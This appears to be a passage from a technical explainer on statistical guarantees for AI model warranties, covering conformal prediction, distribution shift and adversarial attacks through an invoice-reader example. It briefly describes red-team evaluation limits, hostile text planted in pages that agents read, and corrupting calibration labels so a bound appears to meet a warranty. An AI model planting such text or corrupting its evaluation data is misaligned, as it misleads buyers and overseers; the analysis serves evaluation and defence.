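Drug regulators use this "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. A thousand invoices without a failure support an upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000. To warrant at most 1 failure in 100,000, the vendor needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the vendor needs about 474,000 cases in total.

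Checking 300,000 invoices at one minute each takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes a method for testing AI systems, acknowledges that labelling on this scale is very time-consuming and suggests generating simulated cases as well. Simulated invoices help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

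A model that meets the promised limit may still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure. The rule of 3 also applies to each group separately. A buyer that supplied 5% of those 300,000 invoices has 15,000 cases without a failure, which support a limit of 1 in 5,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests in which people try to make AI models produce harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on one widely used set of 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate for such prompts is 0.57%. That is good evidence against a harm rate of several percent, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because the chance of a clean result is 59% at the first rate and 77% at the second.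 Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The monthly audit is no better suited to rare failures. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 invoices and the auditor checks 500 a month. If the model fails at exactly that rate, the auditor will find one failure about every 17 years on average. If the true rate is ten times the limit, the auditor will still find nothing in 95% of months. A single failure in a month's sample gives a measured rate of 1 in 500, which is 200 times the limit. A fixed payment for each discovered failure would suit such a promise better than a measured rate, but the vendor's bill would then depend on how many failures people notice.

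### What the errors cost

An error rate counts a misread cent and a misdirected payment as one error each. Suppose two models each misread 200 of 10,000 invoices. Each of model A's errors costs the buyer $500, while 190 of model B's cost nothing and the other ten cost $10,000 each. Both models' error rates are within a warranted limit of 3%, and both sets of errors cost the buyer $100,000, or an average of $10 per invoice. But a small firm could probably absorb regular $500 losses more easily than a sudden loss of $10,000.

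If the parties know the largest possible loss, the error rate gives only a very loose bound on the average cost. With a 3% error rate and a maximum loss of $100,000 per invoice, the expected loss is at most $3,000 per invoice. Conformal risk control can give a tighter bound by working with the losses in dollars, but it still limits only the expected loss, which is the same for models A and B.

Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control to measures of the worst outcomes, including conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss among a chosen fraction of the costliest cases. For the worst 0.1% of invoices, it is $500 for model A and $10,000 for model B. The general definition is

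CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − δ)

where L is the loss on one case and 1 − δ is the fraction of worst cases, here 0.001. Because CVaR is the minimum over all t, the expression for any single t is at least as large. The vendor therefore fixes a t before looking at the calibration data, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − δ), and runs ordinary conformal risk control on the new values. The usual conditions still apply, including monotone losses. The invoice reader meets that one if the setting is how readily it refers invoices to a clerk and a referred invoice counts as costing nothing.

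The extra protection requires a lot of data, for much the same reason as with rare failures. Dividing by 1 − δ magnifies the allowance that conformal risk control makes for the unseen case. With a maximum of $100,000 and 999 calibration invoices, the lowest limit the vendor can certify for the worst 0.1% is $100,000, which is no lower than the maximum itself. With 99,999 invoices, the lowest possible limit is $1,000.

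A limit on CVaR also applies to one invoice at a time, so it doesn't limit the total loss when a single fault affects many customers at once. If the vendor caps its payments to make the calculation possible, the buyer bears any loss above the cap.

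## Do the guarantees hold when the data in use differ from the test data?

Suppose 90% of the vendor's test invoices are typed and 10% are handwritten. The invoice reader misreads 1% of the typed ones and 11% of the handwritten ones, so its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. After the sale, the buyer takes on many small suppliers, and the handwritten share rises to 30%. The error rate is now 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. The model reads each kind of invoice as well as before, but the vendor will have to pay in about 85% of months.

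The guarantees described so far do not apply here, because the new invoices are not exchangeable with the test invoices. Statisticians have developed several methods that restore some protection. Those that require the vendor to know less about the shift tend to give weaker guarantees or cost more.

### Reweighting the test cases

The invoice buyer has a covariate shift, since the right reading of any given invoice is the same as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such shifts by giving more weight to the kinds of test case that have become more common. The weight of an input x is

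w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in testing)

A typed invoice gets a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78, and a handwritten one gets 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. If the model misread 9 typed and 11 handwritten invoices out of 1,000 in testing, the weighted number of errors is 9 × 0.78 + 11 × 3 = 40, and the corrected error rate is 4%.

Weighted conformal prediction applies these weights to the calibration scores. For a 5% error level, the threshold becomes the score below which 95% of the total weight falls, instead of 95% of the cases. The method includes the new case's weight in that total and treats its score as infinitely bad. The answer sets then contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time on the new mix of invoices.

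Reweighting works only if every kind of input that arrives in use could also have appeared in testing. If the vendor tested no handwritten invoices, there are no results to reweight. Testing very few is not much better. Suppose that only 5 of the 1,000 test invoices were handwritten, but 30% of invoices in use are. Each handwritten test invoice then has a weight of 60, and the weights of all the test invoices add up to 1,000. A new handwritten invoice also has a weight of 60, which is 60 ÷ 1,060, or 5.7%, of the total. The test invoices make up the other 94.3%, which is less than the required 95%, so the method lists all 200 suppliers for every handwritten invoice.

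Uneven weights also make the result less reliable, because a few cases determine most of it. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 1,000 test cases are equivalent to about 692 if 100 of them are handwritten invoices, but to only about 105 if 10 are. With 10, the long-run miss rate varies by about two percentage points around a 5% target, depending on which cases happen to be drawn for calibration.

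Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test cases so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split. It varied about as much when they ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only the effective number of calibration cases, so the rule of thumb worked well here.

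In practice the vendor has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second model to distinguish test inputs from inputs in use. If this model gives an input a probability p of coming from use, the estimated weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires no labels, which helps when labelling is the main expense. In the wing-noise experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. But that data set had only five input variables, while a scanned invoice has millions of pixels. Even with five variables, one of the two estimation methods sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from use, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities.

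They also point out that the weights can be much simpler if the shift comes from one known variable. The invoice vendor could then ignore the pixels and just count handwritten invoices. This assumes that the new suppliers' handwriting is as legible as that in the test set. If it is less legible, the corrected error rate will be too low. PAC-style guarantees also depend on the weights. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives such guarantees on the assumption that the ratio of probabilities is known exactly.

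The larger problem for a warranty is timing, because the vendor can estimate the weights only after the new invoices arrive. Reweighting can therefore correct the threshold from month to month, but it cannot support a fixed promise about a mix of invoices that nobody has seen. The parties could instead let the trigger threshold depend on the mix, for instance by setting it at one and a half times the expected error rate. The trigger threshold would then be 3% when 10% of the invoices are handwritten and 6% when 30% are. The vendor would answer only for how well the model reads each kind of invoice, and the buyer would bear the risk of a harder mix.

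### A change in the mix of right answers

Under label shift, some correct answers become more common, but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. In fraud detection, for example, fraudulent payments might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 while criminals use the same methods.

Angelopoulos and colleagues handle label shift with the same weighted method, basing the weights on how much more or less common each answer has become. A fraudulent payment in the calibration set gets a weight of 5, and a legitimate one gets slightly less than 1. The vendor can estimate the new share of fraud without labels. Suppose the model flags 98% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones, and the share of all payments it flags rises from 1.1% in testing to 1.5% in use. The new share of fraud, π, must then satisfy 0.98π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.015, so π is about 0.5%.

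Some warranties don't need this correction. The insurer Mosaic gives the example of a fraud model that must catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. This rate is measured only on fraudulent transactions, so it doesn't depend on how common they are. Choosing such a metric can therefore protect a warranty against label shift. But if criminals change their methods and new fraud no longer looks like the old, the model may catch less than 98% of it, and the estimate of how much fraud there is will also be wrong.

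### Protection against every shift of a given size

Both kinds of reweighting require the vendor to know what form the shift takes. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue that covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift. On nine public data sets, they found that ordinary conformal prediction often missed its 95% target after quite small artificial shifts in the inputs. Their method covers every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data, whether the inputs, the answers or both change.

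They measure distance with a family of formulas called f-divergences. One of these, for a change from shares p to shares q, is

D = ½ × Σ (q − p)² / p

For the change from 10% to 30% handwritten, this is ½ × (0.2²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.1), or about 0.22. If the model's error rate on the original distribution is ε, the highest error rate on any distribution within distance ρ is

ε + √(2ρ × ε(1 − ε))

provided that the result is below 100%. With ε = 2% and ρ = 0.22, it is about 11.3%, although the actual shift raised the error rate only to 4%. The formula is so pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that the whole shift consists of invoices the model misreads.

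By the same calculation, to keep misses within 5% for every shift of this size, the supplier lists can miss no more than about 0.46% of the time on the original distribution. With 999 calibration invoices, this moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to about the 996th. The lists would be much longer, and their length would depend on the few calibration invoices with the highest scores.

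Someone also has to choose the distance. The guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than the chosen distance, and Cauchois and colleagues describe their method for estimating a plausible amount of shift as "still heuristic". In a warranty, the buyer would want a larger distance for more protection, while the vendor would want a smaller one so that it could offer shorter lists. The two sides could not easily settle a dispute afterwards, because the distance includes changes in the right answers, which nobody can measure without labels.

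### How much coverage a shift can cost

Another approach is to keep the ordinary method and calculate how badly it can fail. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the handwritten share rises from 10% to 30%, and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.2. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

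2/(n + 1) × Σ (distance between calibration case i and the new case)

where n is the number of calibration cases. In the example, every calibration invoice comes from the old mix, so the limit is about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A method with a 95% target is then sure of covering only 55%. To keep the possible loss within one percentage point, the total variation distance would have to be at most 0.005, which means that the handwritten share could move by only half a percentage point.

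The bound is therefore reassuring for tiny shifts and almost useless for large ones. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that depends only on changes in the scores, so a new paper colour makes no difference if it doesn't affect the model's output. But a score measures how poorly the model's output fits the right answer, so the vendor needs labels for the data in use to measure how much the scores have changed.

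Barber and colleagues reduce the loss by giving recent cases more weight. The vendor could, for example, multiply a case's weight by 0.99 for each newer case. Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these require no knowledge of what has changed, and they don't weaken the guarantee if nothing has. After a sudden change, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of labelled cases since the change. This limit falls below five percentage points after 300 cases and below one after 500. The disadvantage is that the method effectively relies on about 200 cases, however many the vendor has labelled.

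Barber and colleagues tested giving recent data more weight on two and a half years of Australian electricity records, predicting how much power moved between two states. The ordinary method, with a 90% target, covered 85.2% of cases overall and far fewer over a long stretch in the middle. Giving recent records more weight raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which shows that the order of the data caused the failure. They acknowledge that if new cases do not resemble the old ones at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

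### Moving the threshold after each labelled case

The vendor can also let the threshold respond to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with an ordinary conformal method and adjust its error level after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error level, αₜ is the level the method uses for case t, and errₜ is 1 if the list of answers left out the true one (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a 5% target and γ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and makes the next list longer. A hit raises αₜ by 0.00025 and makes the next list slightly shorter. Nineteen hits cancel out one miss, so αₜ can stay roughly level only if about one list in twenty misses.

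The method meets the target in the long run on any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent has chosen. If αₜ falls below 0, the method lists all 200 suppliers. That list cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the method gives an empty list, which is certain to miss, and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The total change in αₜ over T cases is γ times the difference between the allowed and the actual number of misses, so that difference has a limit too:

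|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the method starts at α₁ = 5%, the number of misses differs from the allowed number by at most 191, whether the method has handled a thousand cases or a million.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a 90% coverage target. The ordinary method clearly failed for four of the twelve stocks they examined, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose fluctuations it did not cover during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year periods, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

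A forecaster of share prices learns the right answer every day for free, but the invoice vendor has to pay someone to find it, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that see the right answer only when they ask for it, and that make no prediction in those cases. If the auditor labels 500 random invoices a month, the method can adjust only 500 times a month, so it adapts slowly.

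### Why a long-run average is a weak promise

The adaptive guarantee assumes nothing about the data, but it is much weaker than the ordinary one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that without assumptions, no useful guarantee is possible for a single step, which leaves only averages over time. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the proof depends only on how αₜ responds to the record of hits and misses, not on the quality of the model.

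A vendor could therefore meet the same target without a model. It could list all 200 suppliers for nineteen invoices, give an empty list for the twentieth, and repeat. Exactly 5% of the lists would miss the correct supplier. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trick of this kind, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar one among its baselines to show that a method can have perfect long-run coverage and still be useless. The random supplier lists in the earlier example at least had the same chance of being right on every invoice, whereas here the buyer knows that every twentieth list will be wrong.

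The average is also a poor guide to any one month. Only too many misses would breach a warranty, and counting from the day the method starts, misses can exceed the 5% allowance by at most 11. That is a strong guarantee for the first few thousand cases taken together. But under a monthly warranty the count restarts each month, and by then αₜ may have moved a long way. After many easy invoices, it can climb so high that the lists become very short. If hard invoices then arrive, it takes many misses to bring αₜ back down. From an arbitrary starting point, misses can exceed the allowance by up to 202, so in a month with 500 labelled invoices the guarantee permits 227 misses, or 45%.

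*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) later added bounds for shorter periods. These bounds loosen the more the ideal setting moves during the period, so they are weakest in the months when the buyer most needs protection.

Reacting faster makes the lists less stable. Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the limit on surplus misses from 202 to 22, but each miss then changes αₜ by almost as much as the 5% target itself, and the lists swing between very long and very short. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. If a perfect method has exactly a 5% chance of missing on each of 10,000 invoices, the number of misses will vary by chance around 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A method that keeps the number much closer to 500 has to make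 some lists longer or shorter than they should be, even when the data are stable. Gui and colleagues show that there is no such distortion, beyond a constant factor, if the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. They also construct a method that uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the long-run average is about to leave the permitted range.

An invoice reader that gives single answers could use the adaptive method to adjust its confidence threshold. If the data shifted badly, the reader might keep its error rate over all invoices within the limit by sending nearly all of them to the clerk. The minimum share of invoices that the reader must answer therefore matters even more when the threshold can move.

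### Coverage measured under real shifts

Error rates can rise even when researchers try to reproduce the original test. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment by Recht and others, who built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new sets. A similar increase would raise the invoice reader's error rate from 2% to between 3% and 4%, which would reach or exceed the warranted limit.

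The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harsher test. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight models that fill in fields on supply-chain records, a task not far from reading invoices. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020 and then used them on later records. The target was 90%. Each calibration set had at least 35,000 cases, so bad luck in the calibration draw cannot explain the results, which are averages over 50 training runs:

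| Field that the model predicts | Possible answers | Reliance on the most important input | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
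| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

Three models failed almost completely, while one lost nothing. Lee attributes much of the difference to how heavily each model relied on a single input. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied on the sales document number, and hardly any numbers from the training period reappeared in the test period. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one input, the sales organisation, but this changed much less. Document numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because no model lost more than two percentage points when Lee repeated the exercise with records from 2018 and 2019, which would also have had new document numbers.

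The result is still useful to anyone deciding whether to warrant a model, because a vendor can measure how much the model relies on one input before selling it. Across sixteen prediction tasks, eight of them from outside the supply-chain data, coverage tended to fall more when the model relied more on one input. The pattern held for the type of model Lee mainly studied, which combines many small decision trees in sequence, but was weak for neural networks.

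Two of Lee's other findings count against a warranty. Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm for all eight models, including the one that lost no coverage, and the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to how much coverage a model lost. The three worst models also became more confident as they failed, so an abstention rule based on confidence would probably have missed most of their errors.

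Lee then applied adaptive conformal inference, which raised the coverage of the three worst models by between 48 and 72 percentage points and restored the long-run average. For sales group, however, the answer sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible groups, so a clerk would get a list of more than 300 names and learn very little from it.

Moving a model to a new place can reduce coverage as much as a pandemic can. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated five models that predict chronic kidney disease, again with a 90% target. Four of the five met the target on test cases from the original source. The paper treats a demonstration sample of records from another hospital as a stress test. Coverage on that sample was between 21% and 25%, while picking one of the two possible answers at random would have been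 right about half the time.

Shift can also make a guarantee too cautious. In *Green SARC*, a framework for limiting what AI agents spend, Besanson (2026) used conformal prediction to predict an upper limit on the number of tokens (the units of text AI services charge for) in a model's next response. Limits derived from short conversations held 98.8% of the time when applied to long ones, against a target of 90%. The adaptive method brought this down to 90.0%. These forecasts concerned costs, so they provide no direct evidence about wrong answers. But they show that a model can comfortably meet its warranty while the buyer loses out, here because the system would refuse work that the budget could have covered. Barber and colleagues note that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will make coverage too low or too high.

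### Concept shift without labels

None of these methods can detect concept shift. Suppose the buyer's accountants exclude tax from "amount due", as in the earlier example, and 60% of the invoices include tax. The model continues to report the amount with tax, so its error rate rises from 2% to about 61%. The invoices, the model's answers and its confidence scores are the same as before, so no calculation that uses only these can detect the change.

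Reweighting doesn't help, because the mix of inputs is the same and every weight equals 1. Protection against all shifts within a stated distance works only if someone chose a large enough distance beforehand. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on unlabelled cases from use, treating the model's own predictions as labels. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the answer sets larger. The guarantee assumes a limit on how far the inputs with a given label have moved. In the tax example, the method would treat the model's wrong amounts as correct.

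Fresh labels would quickly reveal the problem, since an auditor who checked ten invoices would expect to find about six errors. But if the new rule affected only one invoice in a hundred, the error rate would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the auditor could not reliably detect that rise from a single month's sample of 500. The auditor also has to know about the new rule. An auditor who still labels invoices by the old definition will find an error rate of 2% every month, while the buyer pays the wrong amount on most of its invoices.

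## Do the guarantees hold when someone chooses inputs to make the model fail?

Suppose fraudsters learn about the invoice reader and start sending the buyer invoices designed to be misread. These make up 2% of all invoices, and the model misreads 60% of them. It still misreads 2% of the rest, so its overall error rate is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 60% = 1.96% + 1.2% ≈ 3.2%

This is above the warranted 3%, and the vendor will have to pay in about half of all months. If attacks succeed 60% of the time, the error rate reaches 3% once one invoice in 58 is an attack.

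The vendor can't estimate either of these percentages from its test. A fraudster searches for an invoice that the model will read unusually badly, so a successful attack breaks exchangeability by design. The fraudster also decides how many invoices to send, and can repeat whatever worked last time. The shifts in the previous section, such as new suppliers writing by hand, weren't meant to confuse the model.

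Ordinary conformal prediction fails under attack. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an image classifier by making very small changes to images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Coverage fell almost to zero.

Having a model abstain when its confidence is low doesn't solve the problem of inputs chosen to make it fail. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions based on pages they read. When hostile text was planted in those pages, one model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, while its average confidence was still 83.4%. A stricter confidence threshold rejected more predictions but did not reliably remove the errors. Confidence on clean cases is also a poor guide to how well a model will resist manipulation. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) exposed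 language models to peers that gave wrong answers. Two models that started with similar confidence changed their answers in 16% and 76% of cases.

### Enlarging the answer sets

Robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and co-authors introduced in 2021, restores the guarantee against limited attacks. The vendor first defines which changes an attacker may make, usually all those that move the input by at most a distance r, called the radius. For images, the usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The vendor then works out how far any such change could move a score, and enlarges the answer sets enough to allow for it.

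In the earlier example, the threshold score was 0.88, so the model listed every supplier it gave a probability of at least 12%. If no allowed change to an invoice can move a score by more than 0.05, the vendor can raise the threshold to 0.93 and list every supplier with at least 7%. The true supplier's score on the untouched invoice is at most 0.88 at least 95% of the time. In those cases, tampering can raise the score to at most 0.93, so the longer list still contains the true supplier. The guarantee holds even if an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each invoice, but the 95% is still an average over invoices.

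The hard part is to find how far a score can move, because a neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in its input. Gendler and co-authors used randomized smoothing. They ran the model on many copies of each input, added different random noise to each copy, and averaged the scores. Noisy copies of an image look much like noisy copies of a slightly altered version, so the average changes slowly whatever the model. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies of the original pass some test, then the share for any allowed alteration is at least

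Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, a share of 90% can fall to 78% but no lower.

The original method treated an average over a limited number of copies as exact. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that the method listed every possible label once later researchers corrected for this. Improved versions gave useful sets of labels but needed up to about 10,000 model runs per input.

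### Fewer model runs

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 runs on CIFAR-10. For each possible label, they count the share of noisy copies whose score passes a threshold, and they accept the label if the share is large enough. They set the required share at 60% and calibrated the score threshold to match. To protect against changes within a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the formula lowers the required share to 40%, apart from a small correction for the limited number of copies. The lower share is the same for every input, so they calculate it only once. As with the original method, the coverage guarantee holds for every allowed change, but only on average over inputs.

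*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a method that needs only one noisy copy. It applies the formula to the coverage rate itself. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack with the same noise and radius, it calibrates for 96.3% coverage without an attack. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a large model took 33 seconds with one copy and 71 minutes with 128. The answer sets with one copy were about as large as those from the previous method with 64 to 128 copies.

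This guarantee is weaker because it averages over the random noise as well as the inputs. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it, so the vendor has to draw new noise for every invoice. But a fraudster who can resubmit the same invoice gets a new draw, and another chance of success, each time.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids noise by building the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does. The score can then move by at most a known multiple of the radius, and one ordinary model run is enough. The guarantee again covers every allowed change and averages over inputs. But the vendor has to train a special network, and the approach excludes attention-based models, which include today's language models.

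All the results below are for a 90% coverage target:

| Method | Data set | Radius | Average set size | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2024 version | ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111 | 1 |
| One noisy copy | ImageNet | 0.06 | 14 | 1 |
| One noisy copy | ImageNet | 0.12 | 18 | 1 |
| One noisy copy | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1 |
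| One noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 1 |
| One noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 10 | 1 |

The first two rows come from Massena and colleagues, who ran the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) for comparison. The other rows use different models, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Even in the best ImageNet result, only 14% of the sets at a radius of 0.06 contained one label, which is awkward for a product that gives single answers. At a radius of 0.75, the CIFAR-10 method has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which requires nearly 370 calibration images. Each run had only about 205, so the method listed all ten labels.

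A vendor that wants to keep its sets short can instead measure how much coverage an attack could remove. Massena and colleagues take fresh labelled cases, count those in which some allowed change could push the right answer out of the ordinary set, and apply the exact binomial bound with a correction. Suppose ordinary supplier lists have a target miss rate of 5%, and changes up to a certain size could make 80 of 1,000 fresh lists miss the right answer. The vendor can then state with 95% confidence that the miss rate under attacks up to that size is at most about 12%. The correction makes such statements valid for all attack sizes at once. This PAC-style guarantee applies to the particular product that was calibrated. Massena and colleagues also found a mathematical mistake in the theorem that Gendler and co-authors had offered for the same purpose. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction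 Sets* had repeated the mistake.

### Approving single answers

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to the input can alter the model's prediction. The system gives its answer when it has such a proof and abstains otherwise. With randomized smoothing, computing the certificate takes about 2,000 model runs per image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the proof with a check that takes little computation. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images, then use conformal risk control to choose a confidence threshold at which the check rarely approves an image that the certificate would reject.

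The full certificate holds for every input it approves, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The quick check guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will be approved after an attack has changed the prediction. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the quick check approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Approval took one model run, and the whole process took 51, including those that produced the label. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects an image, it approves 72% of images but needs 829 runs on average.

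The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the check approves 56% of them, nearly 9% of the approved answers could be false approvals. The certificate also concerns stability, not accuracy. On ImageNet, 48.5% of all images were both approved and correctly labelled, so about 13.5% of the approved answers were wrong for reasons unrelated to any attack. A warranted error rate would have to include both false approvals and these wrong labels.

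The method also works on text, where the radius is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker may insert. It approved 71% of the articles in a news collection when the attacker could insert one token, but only 4.5% when the attacker could insert five.

### Calibrating with attacked data

The vendor can also attack its own calibration cases and calibrate on the results. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that coverage then stays close to the target for a range of attack strengths. With a 90% target, for example, coverage might stay between 88% and 92%. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves the range of attack strengths upwards. The ordinary average guarantee applies only if attackers use the same method and strength as the vendor used in calibration. Otherwise the result is an approximation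 that assumes small attacks and a smooth model, and it doesn't protect against the worst allowed change.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested this approach on language models that classify network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. The sender controls some features of the traffic, such as packet counts and durations, but not others. Li made random changes to the features under the sender's control and measured coverage on three public data sets, with a 95% target:

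| Data set | Ordinary calibration | Reweighted calibration | Calibration on changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Calibrating on changed traffic restored coverage, but on CIC-IDS-2018 the sets averaged 4.2 of the five possible labels. Reweighting worked poorly because the changed traffic hardly overlapped with the original.

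Li then simulated an attacker who tries 20 changes, sees the model's score for each and keeps the worst. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another, even when calibration used changed traffic. The calibration changes were random, so they no longer matched the ones the attacker selected.

Li's other solution is to remove every feature that the attacker can influence, including those calculated from features the attacker controls. The attacker then can't change the model's input, so each answer set is the same with or without an attack. This holds for every input, however much the attacker knows, though the 95% coverage is still an average. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attack attempts changed the model's input. Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points, from more than 99%, but with all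 the features, accuracy under the same attack was between 5% and 12%. Li found the calculated features by trial and error, so the method could miss one that changes only under rare conditions.

### Corrupted calibration data

An attacker who can reach the calibration data can weaken the guarantee before the product is in use. For the supplier lists, the threshold is the 950th smallest of 999 scores. Suppose an attacker relabels ten invoices on which the true supplier scored above the threshold, so that the labels match the model's answers. Those ten scores become low, and the threshold falls to what was the 940th smallest score. The lists then miss the true supplier about 6% of the time instead of 5%. In general, k corrupted labels can add at most k/(n + 1) to the average miss rate, where n is the number of calibration cases. A labeller who accepts the model's answers without checking them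 has the same effect as an attacker.

Corruption in the other direction makes the product useless. If 50 ordinary invoices get labels that the model considers almost impossible, the 950th smallest score comes from one of them, and the model lists nearly all 200 suppliers. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes both effects in systems where several parties submit scores calculated on their own data. A vendor would face this risk if it calibrated its model on scores reported by its buyers.

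The exact binomial bound is just as vulnerable. If the model misread 30 of the 1,000 test invoices, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 4%. If corrupted labels hide ten of those errors, the count falls to 20 and the bound to 2.9%, which appears to support the 3% warranty.

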